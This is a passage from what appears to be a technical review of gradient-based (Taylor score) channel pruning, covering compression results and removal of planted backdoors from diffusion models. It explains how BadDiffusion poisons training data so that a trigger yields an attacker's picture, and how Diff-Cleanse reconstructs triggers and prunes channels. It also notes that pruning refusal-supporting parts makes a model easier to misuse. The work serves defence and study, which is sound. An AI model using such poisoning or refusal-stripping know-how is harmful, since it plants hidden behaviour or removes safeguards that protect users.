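Training software normally returns one gradient per batch, already averaged over the examples in it. Squaring that gradient and then averaging over batches is a mixture of the two orders, and batch size sets the proportions. If a gate's gradient has mean *m* and variance *s*² across independent examples, the expected squared gradient for batches of *B* examples is

m² + s²/B.

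Suppose one channel's gate gradient is always 1, while another's averages 0 with a variance of 9. With one example per batch, the expected scores are 1 and 9. With 256 examples per batch, they are 1 and 0.035, so the ranking flips. Larger batches reduce the contribution of effects that vary between examples, while using more batches only makes the scores less noisy.

Molchanov and colleagues used 10 small batches between pruning steps for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For the much larger ImageNet, they used 30 batches of 256, or 7,680 images per step. They also tried squaring each example's gradient separately. In most of their tests, the resulting scores agreed less well with measured importance, and the change did not improve the pruning of an 18-layer network. They suspect this was because the change also replaced the square of a sum with a sum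 of squares. These results conflict with the link to Fisher information, which would favour per-example gradients.

The coefficient of 0.9 in the pruning loop smooths the scores across pruning steps. Each new running score is nine-tenths the old one and one-tenth the latest measurement, so a measurement loses about half its influence after seven steps. This keeps one unusual set of batches from getting a channel pruned, but it also delays the response to real changes. If deleting one channel makes its backup essential, the backup's running score reflects only a tenth of the increase in its measured score at the next step.

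### Accumulating over diffusion timesteps

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time, often in 1,000 timesteps. The same network handles every timestep. During training, it receives a real image with noise added and predicts that noise. Higher timesteps have more noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction, so there is a separate loss at each timestep.

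Fang and colleagues introduced a way to combine these losses, which they call Diff-Pruning:

```
largest = 0
for t = 0, 1, 2, ... up to the last timestep:
    loss = squared error of the predicted noise at timestep t
    largest = the larger of largest and loss
    if loss / largest ≤ threshold: stop
    add the gradient of loss to each weight's total
score of a channel = sum over its weights of |weight × total gradient|
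```

The absolute value comes after the sum over timesteps but before the sum over weights. Opposite gradients at two timesteps therefore cancel, but products of opposite sign from two weights both add to the score.

The threshold leaves out the noisiest timesteps because the loss there is close to zero, and where the network already predicts well, the slope carries little information about the effect of removal. It leaves them out even though errors at those timesteps have a large effect on the finished image, since later steps build on them. On CIFAR-10, the loss at timestep 250 is only 5 per cent of its maximum. Fang and colleagues cut the computation of a CIFAR-10 model by 44 per cent, retrained it, and measured the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). Scoring on the first 244 timesteps gave 5.29 and scoring on all 1,000 gave 5.49.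 The difference is modest, since even pruning at random gave 5.62. On a dataset of faces, scoring on all timesteps did better, giving 6.24 compared with 6.52 for the same threshold.

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) adapted the method in *Diff-Cleanse* to remove backdoors. They observed that the loss on backdoored inputs is largest at the noisiest timesteps, so they accumulate gradients only there, whereas Diff-Pruning leaves those timesteps out. Their formula uses the same timesteps for the score on clean inputs. The loss on clean inputs is small at those timesteps, so by Diff-Pruning's reasoning the gradients carry little information about which channels clean images need.

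### Lowest scores, highest scores and protected sets

Compression deletes the channels with the lowest scores. For behaviour removal, choosing the channels with the highest scores on target data is not enough, because channels that every output depends on also score highly there. Researchers therefore also use the preservation score, in one of two ways.

Jiang and colleagues compare each channel's score on backdoored inputs with its score on clean ones and delete the channels with the largest difference. Orgad and colleagues take the parts with the highest target scores and spare any that also rank near the top on preservation data. They prune individual weights, but the same rule for channels would be:

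```
target[c]   = −(average gate gradient of c on target data)
preserve[c] = absolute score of c on preservation data
candidates  = the fraction q of channels with the highest target[c]
protected   = the fraction p of channels with the highest preserve[c]
delete every candidate that is not in protected
```

The two rules can select different channels. Suppose channel A scores 20 on target data and 12 on preservation data, and channel B scores 7 and 1. The differences are 8 and 6, so subtraction deletes A first, even though ordinary abilities depend on it heavily. If both channels are candidates and only A is in the protected set, the other rule keeps A and deletes B.

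Subtraction also depends on the scale of the two losses. Doubling the preservation loss would change the differences to −4 and 5 and reverse the choice. A protected set depends only on rankings within each dataset, so rescaling a loss has no effect. However, a channel just outside the protected set gets no protection, and the researcher has to choose two cut-offs instead of one.

### What the sign adds

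Absolute and squared scores do not distinguish a channel that produces a behaviour from one that suppresses it. Orgad and colleagues therefore keep the sign for target data and exclude weights that suppress harmful answers. They use absolute scores for preservation data, which makes sense because a large change in either direction is a reason to leave a weight alone. Jiang and colleagues use absolute scores for both, so their ranking could in principle select a channel that suppresses the backdoor. Their stated aim is to maximise the absolute change in the backdoor loss, which would include a large fall in that loss, meaning a stronger backdoor.

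Papers also differ in which sign means support. Orgad and colleagues write the signed score as w·g instead of −g·w, so the weights with the most negative scores support the harmful answer most. A score of −0.6 in their convention is equivalent to 0.6 in the other, and both predict that deleting the weight will raise the loss by 0.6.

The meaning of −g·w also depends on which answer the loss measures. If a researcher computes the loss on refusals instead of harmful answers, a high value marks parts that support refusing, and deleting them would make the model easier to misuse.

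A signed channel score has to add the products g·w with their signs, as a gate does. Summing absolute values discards those signs, so no later step can recover the direction of the channel's effect.

### Comparing scores across layers

Diff-Pruning deletes the same percentage of channels from every layer, so it only compares scores within a layer. Ranking channels across the whole network makes it possible to cut mostly from layers with many unneeded channels, but it requires scores that are comparable between layers. Gate gradients are comparable in principle because they all estimate a change in the same loss, and Molchanov and colleagues rank gates across all layers without rescaling. Sums of absolute values are harder to compare because the number of terms varies between layers. With one term per weight, the score of a filter with 512 input channels and 3-by-3 kernels has 4,608 terms,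 about 170 times as many as that of a 3-by-3 filter applied to the three colour channels of an image.

The *DepGraph* experiments show how much accuracy can be lost by ranking channels on scores that are not comparable. Fang and colleagues cut the computation of VGG-19, an image classifier with 73.5 per cent accuracy, to a third. When every layer lost the same share of channels, scoring layers separately gave 71.4 per cent and scoring coupled groups gave 71.6. When a global ranking decided how much each layer lost, separate scoring gave 53.2 per cent, group scoring 72.5 and random choice 70.8. These scores were based on the size of the weights, after extra training that pushed unimportant weights towards zero, so the figures do not carry over directly to Taylor scores, but ranking incomparable scores globally is a risk there too.

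Most remedies rescale the scores or limit which parts are ranked against each other. Fang and colleagues divide each score by the average of the highest scores in its group. *AgenticPruner* (2026) describes Isomorphic Pruning, a method that ranks parts only against others with the same structure. Wang and colleagues normalise scores before ranking them across the model, and do not prune the first tenth of the transformer blocks or the last block.

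Sah, Chhabra and colleagues (2026), in *PruneNAS*, decide which channels to remove using an integer linear programme, an optimisation method for choosing among whole-number options. For every coupled group, they list several possible cuts, each with the computation it saves and the total score of the channels it deletes. The programme picks one cut per group to minimise the total score lost while meeting the target for computation. In most of their experiments, no group may lose more than 70 per cent of its channels, because a ranking can otherwise remove almost all of a layer's channels. Adding up the losses assumes that cuts in different groups do not interact, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

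Pruning the same percentage of channels from every layer is poorly suited to removing a behaviour. If a backdoor depends on a few channels in one layer, this method removes irrelevant channels from all the other layers and may still miss some of those few.

### Scoring once or repeatedly

Deleting a channel changes the scores of the remaining channels. Molchanov and colleagues usually remove about 2 per cent of the original filters at a time and then recompute the scores. When they instead removed 10,000 channels from a 101-layer network in one step and retrained it, the error rate was 25.3 per cent, 0.68 percentage points higher than with repeated scoring.

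In a test without retraining, they also ranked channels by removing each one and measuring the effect, then kept that ranking fixed as pruning went on. It did much worse than a ranking remeasured after each step. A more accurate approximation would not have helped, since the fixed ranking was based on true removal effects and still went out of date.

Sah and colleagues found a larger gap between pruning in one step and pruning in stages under heavy compression. When they cut the computation of an 18-layer flower classifier to a ninth, accuracy was 74.7 per cent with one-step pruning and 82.8 per cent with staged pruning, for the same total amount of training. At a cut of one third, the gap was under one point. Part of the gain probably comes from retraining between cuts, not from the choice of channels.

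The data can also go out of date during pruning. Wang and colleagues score a reasoning model on solutions it generated, but a heavily pruned model no longer writes the same solutions as the original. With 40 per cent of the model removed, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 65.1 per cent when they kept the original solutions and 81.3 per cent when the pruned model wrote new ones at each stage. With 20 per cent removed, new solutions made no difference.

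Jiang et al. and Orgad et al. both score the intact network once and then delete everything selected. This takes little compute, and they delete far fewer parts than compression does, so the scores have less chance to become outdated. But it skips the second round of scoring that could reveal backup channels.

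## Tests against actual removal and in model compression

The most direct check on Taylor scores is to delete each channel in turn, measure the change in loss and compare it with the predicted change. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues did this for image classifiers and found close agreement. Tests of similar gradient estimates in language and robot-control models have since given results ranging from near-perfect agreement to none.

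### Predicted and measured effects in image classifiers

Molchanov and colleagues started with a network small enough for an exhaustive search. It was a version of LeNet, a five-layer classifier, with 16 filters in its first layer and 73 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. To find the best set of filters to delete, they measured the loss for every possible set of each size, including 12,870 sets of eight filters. They compared the results with a greedy search, which deletes the filter whose removal does the least harm, measures the remaining filters again, and repeats. Removing all 16 filters this way takes at most 136 measurements. The exhaustive search was not significantly better when only a few filters were removed, so they adopted the greedy search as their standard.

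All four hidden layers were then pruned without retraining. Pruning by first-order or second-order Taylor scores removed nearly as many units as the greedy search before the loss reached 1.0. Ranking units by weight size did as badly as choosing them at random.

For larger networks, they used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18, a design with skip connections), the correlations with measured importance were:

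| Score | First convolution in each block | Second convolution in each block | All layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order, gate after batch normalisation | 0.955 | 0.811 | 0.924 |
| Second-order, gate after batch normalisation | 0.968 | 0.849 | 0.957 |
| First-order, gate before batch normalisation | 0.275 | 0.811 | 0.295 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.660 | 0.677 | 0.861 |

Moving the gate from after batch normalisation to before it made the score nearly useless for the first convolution, because the normalisation layer directly after that convolution undoes small changes in the gate. The second convolution has no normalisation layer directly after it, and its correlation did not change. The second-order score did not solve the problem, reaching a correlation of only 0.376 for the first convolution when the gate was before batch normalisation.

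Weight magnitude did fairly well across all layers, at 0.861, but much worse within the blocks. A ranking of every channel in a network can look accurate just because it puts channels in important layers above those in unimportant ones.

For three networks trained on ImageNet, Molchanov and colleagues measured the true effects on a few thousand images, setting one filter at a time to zero. The Spearman correlations over all layers were:

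| Network | First-order Taylor score, gate after batch normalisation | Weight magnitude | 2016 activation version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-101 | 0.965 | 0.587 | 0.287 |
| VGG11 | 0.999 | 0.812 | 0.968 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.932 | 0.300 | 0.472 |

The 2016 version, which multiplies each channel's output by its gradient, worked on VGG11 but failed on the two networks with connections that skip layers. Molchanov and colleagues attribute this to its rescaling of scores between layers, which assumes that all layers are equally important. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the 2016 score's average correlation within single layers was also low on all three networks, at 0.58 to 0.70, compared with 0.85 to 0.97 for the gate score.

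The choice of images made little difference. When the researchers measured the true effects again on test images, the results correlated at 0.96 with the original measurements, and the methods ranked in the same order.

They also report Pearson correlations above 0.92 for ResNet-101 and DenseNet-201. Pearson correlation compares the values themselves instead of their ranks. They conclude that the score predicts each channel's effect almost exactly, but a high correlation doesn't show this, because predictions that were all a quarter of the true size would still correlate perfectly. For VGG11, the Pearson correlation was only 0.80 despite the near-perfect ranking.

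The comparison also leaves out the sign of the change in loss, because measured importance is the square of that change. The correlations therefore don't measure how often the signed score used for behaviour removal correctly predicts whether removing a channel raises or lowers the loss.

### Gradient estimates in language and robot-control models

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off one hidden unit in the large language model Qwen3-1.7B changed the loss so little that noise could easily hide the effect. The researchers therefore ranked the units within each layer and switched them off in groups of 50 neighbouring ranks, in all layers at once. The correlation between a group's average score and its effect on the loss was 0.71. Their score measures a unit's local impact and is not a Taylor score, but tests of a Taylor score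 on single units would face the same problem with noise.

Most tests in language models use larger components and replace a component's output instead of deleting it. In activation patching, researchers replace the output with its value on another input and measure how the model's answer changes. Attribution patching estimates this change as the gradient multiplied by the difference between the new and old outputs. If the new output is zero, the estimate is minus the gradient times the old output, which is the signed Taylor score for a gate. These tests therefore come close to testing the score, although replacement is usually less drastic than removal.

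The agreement between estimated and measured effects varies widely between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The Pearson correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.006 for the outputs of feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, on the task of completing a sentence with the correct one of two names. Replacing the ordinary gradients with coefficients from a different set of rules for working backwards through the network raised the correlation to 0.956, so one backward pass was evidently enough for a good estimate, though not with ordinary gradients.

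First-order predictions can be much more accurate for small parts of a calculation. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) scaled down the internal state for one token (a word or piece of a word) at one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The median fall in the log-probability of the correct answer stayed within about 10 per cent of the first-order prediction. The test covered eight worked mathematics solutions and only the quarter of cases with the largest effects. Deleting a channel is a bigger intervention because it changes the calculation for every token.

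Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the main error in the estimates is the second-order term, which depends on how the rest of the network responds to the change. The curvature of the component's own activation function is a poor substitute for the full curvature, which was between 2 and 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with this local curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than making no correction.

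Zhang and Wang's remedy starts with a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. They treat a ratio near 1 as a warning that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the earlier two-channel network with a target of 4.5, the ratio is 4.5 ÷ 1.5 = 3 for the first channel and 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for the second, so both would fail. The ratio tests whether each estimate is the right size, and estimates that fail can still rank the channels correctly, as they do here.

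Components with a high ratio then get a second-order correction, which takes one additional backward pass. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into several steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights. A researcher could use the same approach to check a short list of channels before deleting any, though measuring the true effects of deleting them is also feasible.

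### What compression trials measure

In their best-known compression result, Molchanov and colleagues removed 40 per cent of ResNet-101's operations and 30 per cent of its parameters, and its error on ImageNet rose from 22.63 to 22.65 per cent. Removing 68 per cent of operations raised the error to 24.62 per cent. The speed gains were smaller than these cuts would suggest, and the deeper cut made the network only about 1.5 times as fast on large batches.

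These were leading results in 2019, but later methods have done better. In published results for ResNet-50 listed by Sah and colleagues, the 2019 Taylor method kept 74.5 per cent accuracy with 2.25 billion operations. Several newer methods kept between 75.5 and 76.4 per cent with 2.0 to 2.1 billion, although differences in training also affect such comparisons.

A smaller experiment by Molchanov and colleagues helps explain what a good score contributes. They pruned the first layer of every block in a 20-layer network and retrained it. They also took the shape of each pruned network, meaning the number of channels left in each layer, and trained a network of that shape from scratch. In the harsher of two settings, the accuracies were:

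| Method for choosing channels | Pruned and retrained | Same shape, trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured removal effect | 89.7% | 88.3% |
| First-order Taylor score | 89.8% | 88.2% |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 89.8% | 88.1% |
| Random | 71.5% | 77.9% |
| Weight magnitude | 62.0% | 62.1% |

The Taylor score matched the measured removal effect, so a better approximation could add little. But it also beat random choice by about 10 points when training started from scratch, without the selected channels' weights. Results for random choice varied widely between runs, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Even so, much of the score's advantage here seems to come from setting how many channels each layer keeps, which a score can do well without identifying what any particular channel does.

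Weight magnitude did worst in that experiment but is competitive in others. Sah and colleagues compared several scores for pruning an 18-layer flower classifier, using their optimisation method to decide how much to cut from each group of channels. Averaged over four levels of compression, accuracy was 84.4 per cent with weight magnitude and 84.2 per cent with Taylor scores. Taylor scores did better when pruning left a third of the original computation (86.7 compared with 84.7) and worse when it left a ninth (77.0 compared with 79.8). LAMP, which rescales weight magnitudes within each layer and needs no gradients, had the best average, 85.7. In a separate comparison at a ninth of the original computation, Taylor scores came first with 82.8, slightly ahead of a version of weight magnitude with 82.4.

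Measuring removal effects directly does not guarantee better pruning. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off each attention head in turn and recorded the rise in loss on reasoning problems. They then multiplied each weight's size by a factor between 1 and 10, based on its head's importance, and deleted the weights with the lowest products. They compared this method with Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the size of its inputs and uses no gradients.

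With 10 per cent of Llama-3-8B's weights removed, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 71.5 per cent for the new method and 59.5 per cent for Wanda. With 20 per cent removed, Wanda led by 72.1 to 65.4. Wanda's accuracy rose as it removed more weights, which suggests that these comparisons are noisy. On science questions with 20 per cent removed, the new method scored 70.8 per cent and Wanda 43.9. Part of the inconsistency may arise because the new method gave weights in the feed-forward blocks only the average importance of the attention heads in the same layer.

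### Gradual and one-step pruning

Molchanov and colleagues pruned about half of ResNet-101's 20,096 channels in one step. Accuracy was 0.68 percentage points lower than with gradual pruning.

Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, measured how much importance rankings change when many parts of a language model are removed at once. They pruned attention heads and hidden units from Llama 3 models, then recomputed the scores of the remaining units. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.95 to 0.98 with 10 per cent removed, and 0.69 to 0.77 with 50 per cent removed. Units near the top and bottom mostly kept their places, while those in the middle moved the most.

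A single ranking is therefore reasonable for a small cut but becomes increasingly out of date as more units are removed. *From Local to Global* (2025) introduces GISP, which ranks heads and hidden units across a whole language model and removes them in small steps. At every level of pruning tested, models pruned with GISP predicted text better than models pruned with four methods that rank units within layers or blocks. Pruning in repeated steps also reduced the damage that global ranking caused at high levels of pruning.

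Salim and colleagues deleted the units with the lowest scores, so their results only partly support scoring the network once for behaviour removal. Behaviour removal deletes the units with the highest scores, which could change the ranking of the remaining units much more.

### The data and loss behind the gradient

A Taylor score measures importance for one loss on one set of examples, so changing either can change which channels are kept. The effect is particularly large for models that write out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B, which solved 96.7 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems before pruning. When they removed 30 per cent of the model, using general web text to compute the scores, accuracy fell below 10 per cent for every method they tried, including one based on gradients.

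They then scored the model on mathematics problems, with their own method using the model's own solutions. With 30 per cent removed, the results were:

| Method | School mathematics | Multiple-choice mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpruned model | 96.7% | 87.6% |
| Wanda | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| GISP | 79.7% | 27.1% |
| Taylor score on the model's own solutions | 92.7% | 80.3% |

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning shaped the model around its own way of writing solutions, so those solutions show more accurately which parts it uses. Wanda gained almost nothing from the same change of data. It uses the sizes of weights and inputs, which depend much less on the task than the gradient of the final loss does. The gradient's sensitivity to data is useful for behaviour removal, because a score must respond strongly to its data to pick out one behaviour. It also means that poorly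 chosen target data can give a badly wrong ranking.

Salim and colleagues likewise found that examples from the task of interest, in this case school mathematics, gave a better pruning signal than passages from books, though they used only 32 examples from each source. However, a pruned model may score lower in mathematics without having lost its mathematical ability. With 30 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B removed, its score for following instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41, but it kept more than half its original accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tasks even with 50 per cent removed. Salim and colleagues attribute much of the drop on other tasks to the model answering in the wrong form or giving no coherent answer.

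The choice of loss also matters. Kim, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation*, pruned a robot-control model built on a language model with about seven billion weights. The model now produced movements through a separate output module but still had the parts that predicted actions as tokens during its earlier training, so they could compute gradients from either the old token loss or the error in the movements.

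In one experiment, 45 per cent of the parameters in a robot's language model were removed in one step, and the robot was tested on long simulated tasks. It completed 93.2 per cent of them before pruning. After pruning, it completed 54.4 per cent when the importance scores were computed from the movement error and 50.2 per cent when they were computed from the token loss. It completed none when the parameters were chosen by weight magnitude or at random.

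Retraining almost erased these differences. The two Taylor versions each recovered to 90.0 per cent, weight magnitude to 90.5 and random choice to 87.4. The gaps reappeared when Kim and colleagues changed the simulated tasks in ways the retraining data did not cover. The model pruned with the movement score then succeeded 63.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.6 for weight magnitude and 50.1 for random choice. Kim and colleagues suggest that retraining can adapt the remaining parts to familiar conditions but cannot restore useful parts that pruning removed. A compression trial that reports only accuracy after retraining, on data similar to the training set, can therefore miss most of the difference between a good score and a bad one.

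Salim and colleagues found no benefit from using the same loss for scoring and retraining. They tested two losses, next-word prediction and distillation, in which the pruned model learns to imitate a larger one. Average performance was 0.387 when scoring and retraining used the same loss and 0.393 when they used different ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### From overall loss to one behaviour

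All these trials test how well a score predicts overall performance, so they can miss a channel that matters only for one kind of input. Li and Bhaskara (2025), in *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning*, give the example of a unit that detects whiskers, which may be very important for recognising cats but matter little on average. They use Taylor scores to choose which units to train further rather than which to delete, and they compute a separate score for each class of image. Ranking units by their highest score for any class reduced overall accuracy, because a single class could make a unit look more important than it was.

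Suppose deleting a channel that detects whiskers raises the loss by 2 on cat pictures and has no effect on others. If cats make up 1 per cent of the images, the average loss rises by only 0.02. A second channel, whose deletion raises the loss by 0.05 on every picture, ranks higher overall. Computing the score on cat pictures alone reverses the order, provided the Taylor approximation holds on those pictures. But a third channel, which detects edges, comes first in both rankings because deleting it raises the loss by 3 on every picture. Deleting it would stop the network from recognising almost everything, including cats.

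The correlation between scores and measured effects tests only how well the score predicts the size of the damage. A high correlation therefore cannot be used to distinguish the whisker channel from the edge detector, and it would be just as high in a network where every channel served every class equally.

These correlations also cannot reveal when two channels back each other up. The predicted and measured effects of deleting either one alone are both close to zero, so the score appears accurate for both channels.

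## Removing planted backdoors from diffusion models

Jiang and colleagues built Diff-Cleanse to find and delete the channels behind a backdoor in a diffusion model, and tested it on 196 backdoored models. Deleting 1 to 2 per cent of the channels in each layer and then briefly retraining the model removed the backdoors but modestly reduced image quality. They did not try deleting random channels or retraining without deleting any, so the results are stronger evidence that the whole procedure works than that the importance score picks the right channels.

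### Triggers hidden in noise

The models in these experiments take no text prompt. They start from random noise and remove a little at each timestep until a picture remains. The starting noise is the only input, so an attacker hides the trigger there. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) trained a model that generates new faces from ordinary noise but produces the same picture of a cat whenever an image of glasses is added to the noise.

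Their attack, BadDiffusion, changes the training examples. An ordinary example is a real picture mixed with noise, and by the last timestep it is almost all noise. For a poisoned example, the attacker mixes the cat with noise and a growing share of the glasses, so the last timestep is noise with the glasses showing through. The network learns to reverse both processes. Poisoning 5 per cent of the data was enough, and an attacker could fine-tune a clean public model for a few epochs (passes through the training data). Anyone who downloads the resulting model and tests it on ordinary noise sees normal pictures.

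Jiang and colleagues also tested two other attacks, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The target in *TrojDiff* (2023) can be one fixed picture, a class from the training data, such as horses, or a class outside it, such as handwritten sevens. Its trigger can be a whole image blended into the noise, whereas BadDiffusion adds a smaller pattern (*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, 2024). VillanDiffusion extends BadDiffusion to other types of diffusion model and to faster sampling procedures.

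### Reconstructing a trigger

Diff-Cleanse needs triggered inputs to compute a score, but the defender has only the model and not the trigger, so it searches for a pattern that makes the model produce similar pictures regardless of the noise. It starts with a random pattern, adds it to a batch of noise grids and generates a picture from each. CLIP, a separate image-recognition model, converts every picture into a list of numbers describing its content, and gradient descent adjusts the pattern to make the lists more alike. If the pictures become similar enough within 100 rounds, Diff-Cleanse flags the model as backdoored and keeps the pattern.

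Blank or noisy pictures also resemble one another, so a second term in the objective steers the search away from them. Adding this term raised detection accuracy from between 51 and 75 per cent, depending on the attack, to at least 97 per cent.

The earlier method *Elijah* (2023) searches for a pattern whose effect on the network's predictions persists through every timestep. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, its patterns set off VillanDiffusion backdoors in at most 12 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 83 to 100 per cent for Diff-Cleanse's. Even the successful patterns looked different from the real triggers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that planting a backdoor creates many patterns that can activate it besides the one the attacker chose.

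### Scoring the channels

Diff-Cleanse then scores every channel on clean and triggered inputs, using only the noisiest timesteps:

```
x = 16 clean pictures
e = random noise
r = reconstructed trigger

for t = 950, 951, ... up to the last timestep:
    clean input     = x and e, mixed in the usual proportions for timestep t
    triggered input = clean input + share[t] × r
    clean loss      = squared error between e and the output on the clean input
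    backdoor loss   = squared error between e and the output on the triggered input
    add the gradient of each loss to its own total for every weight

for every channel:
    clean score    = sum over its weights of |weight × total clean gradient|
    backdoor score = sum over its weights of |weight × total backdoor gradient|

in every layer, delete the p per cent of channels with the largest
    backdoor score − clean score
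fine-tune the remaining network
```

The defender does not know the attacker's schedule for adding the trigger, so the defender raises the trigger's share in equal steps from almost 0 at the first timestep to 1 at the last. The defender does not know the attacker's picture either, so uses clean pictures instead. This substitution hardly matters after timestep 950, when almost nothing of the picture is left.

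Both losses compare the network's output with the plain noise e. In BadDiffusion, however, the attacker trained the network to answer a triggered input with the noise plus a share of the trigger. Chou and colleagues' formula for that share simplifies to

√(1 − ᾱ) ÷ (1 + √α),

where α is 1 minus the variance of the noise added at the current timestep, and ᾱ is the product of all the α values so far. The share grows from almost 0 to about a half. The backdoor loss in Diff-Cleanse is therefore high when the backdoor works, especially at the noisiest timesteps, and removing the backdoor should lower it.

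Suppose the noise at one pixel is 0.2 and the trigger's value there is 1. The backdoored network outputs 0.7, and one channel supplies the extra 0.5. If the error is measured against the plain noise, the squared error is 0.25 and its gradient with respect to the channel's gate is 0.5, so the channel gets a high score. If the error is measured against the attacker's target of 0.7, the error and gradient are both zero, even though deleting the channel would end the backdoor. Using the plain noise therefore avoids the problem that gradients vanish when the network has learned a behaviour thoroughly.

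Using plain noise in the loss also reverses the meaning of the sign. A fall in the loss now means a weaker backdoor, whereas it would mean a stronger one if the loss used the attacker's answer. The channel in the example therefore has a signed score of −0.5 even though it supports the backdoor. Diff-Cleanse still selects it because the method takes absolute values. This reasoning applies to attacks that train the network to output part of the trigger, and may not apply to others.

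The clean loss is close to zero at these timesteps, so the clean scores are probably small too. The ranking would then be nearly the same as ranking by the backdoor score alone.

For fine-tuning, the model generates its own pictures from ordinary noise, 6,000 for most datasets and 3,000 for high-resolution faces. The pruned network learns to predict the noise added to these pictures and to match the unpruned network's predictions. The unpruned network still contains the backdoor, but it receives no triggered inputs during this stage, so there is no obvious way for the pruned network to relearn the backdoor from it.

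### Results

The experiments covered 177 clean models and 196 backdoored ones. For BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion, the share of poisoned training data ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, and the triggers came in several sizes. Jiang and colleagues computed the channel scores with reconstructed triggers but measured the attack success rate with the real ones, a fair test of whether the repair worked beyond the pattern used for scoring.

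They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). An image-recognition network called Inception converts real and generated pictures into lists of features, and FID measures how far apart the two collections are. For a single feature, it would be

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

If a feature had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in real pictures, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 in generated ones, the distance would be (2 − 0)² + (2 − 1)² = 5. The full version compares about two thousand features this way and includes the correlations between them. Lower is better, and 0 means the two collections match on all these statistics.

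Jiang and colleagues knew of no other pruning method for backdoored diffusion models, so they compared Diff-Cleanse with Diff-Pruning, the compression method of Fang and colleagues. Diff-Pruning first deletes the channels that matter least to clean pictures, which can end a backdoor if it relies on those channels. For each method, they chose the smallest share of channels that had to be removed to end the backdoor. That share was 1 to 2 per cent for Diff-Cleanse. For Diff-Pruning, it was 7 to 13 per cent according to the paper's main text and 5 to 13 per cent according to its appendix, which includes one type of model where 5 per cent was enough.

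Six of the ten groups of models had these average results after fine-tuning:

| Attack and training pictures | Rise in FID, Diff-Pruning | Rise in FID, Diff-Cleanse | Fall in attack success rate, both methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 8.37 | 3.50 | 100 points |
| BadDiffusion, high-resolution faces | 8.03 | 3.14 | 100 points |
| VillanDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | 4.38 | 2.76 | 96 points |
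| VillanDiffusion, high-resolution faces | 6.82 | 3.99 | 93 points |
| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10 | 6.44 | 4.05 | 100 points |
| TrojDiff, faces | 5.51 | 3.16 | 89 points |

FID rose by an average of 3.5 with Diff-Cleanse and 6.9 with Diff-Pruning across all ten groups. The attack success rate fell equally under both methods because the researchers chose the amount of pruning that would remove the backdoor. Where it fell by less than 100 points, the attack presumably did not always succeed before pruning.

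Much of the remaining damage to image quality may come from the short fine-tuning rather than the missing channels. Fang and colleagues cut the computation of a CIFAR-10 model by 16 per cent, much more than Diff-Cleanse does, yet FID rose only from 4.19 to 4.62. They generally retrained their pruned models on real pictures for 100,000 steps, whereas Diff-Cleanse fine-tunes for fewer than 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The training objective mattered too. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the requirement to match the unpruned network, FID for BadDiffusion models on CIFAR-10 rose by 5.81 instead of 3.96, and attack success did not change.

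The procedure is much faster than training a model from scratch. On one graphics processor, reconstructing a trigger for a CIFAR-10 model took two to eight minutes, scoring and pruning took about a minute, and fine-tuning took about 40 minutes. Training such a model from scratch took 18 to 51 hours.

### Weak triggers and other thresholds

Pruning brought the attack success rate close to zero even when the reconstructed trigger was poor at setting off the backdoor. Jiang and colleagues also varied the threshold of 950 on one model per attack, and every value they tried removed the backdoor. They infer that the same channels respond to the trigger throughout image generation.

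The procedure might also work equally well with good and bad triggers because the choice of channels matters little, and deleting almost any small set before fine-tuning is enough. Comparing the channels selected using a weak trigger with those selected using a strong one could distinguish the two explanations. The score is robust if the channels are the same, but if they differ and both repairs succeed, the particular channels are not essential.

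For two models, Jiang and colleagues also compared fine-tuning on generated pictures with fine-tuning on real ones, and found no significant difference. A defender could therefore repair a downloaded model without its training data. Diff-Cleanse also removed backdoors that the researchers had trained to be less conspicuous.

### A backdoor that changed instead of disappearing

In one BadDiffusion model with a stop-sign trigger, Jiang and colleagues set the trigger-sensitive channels to zero instead of cutting them out. This changed the backdoor but did not remove it, and the model began to produce the attacker's picture even from ordinary noise. They took this as a reason to remove channels physically.

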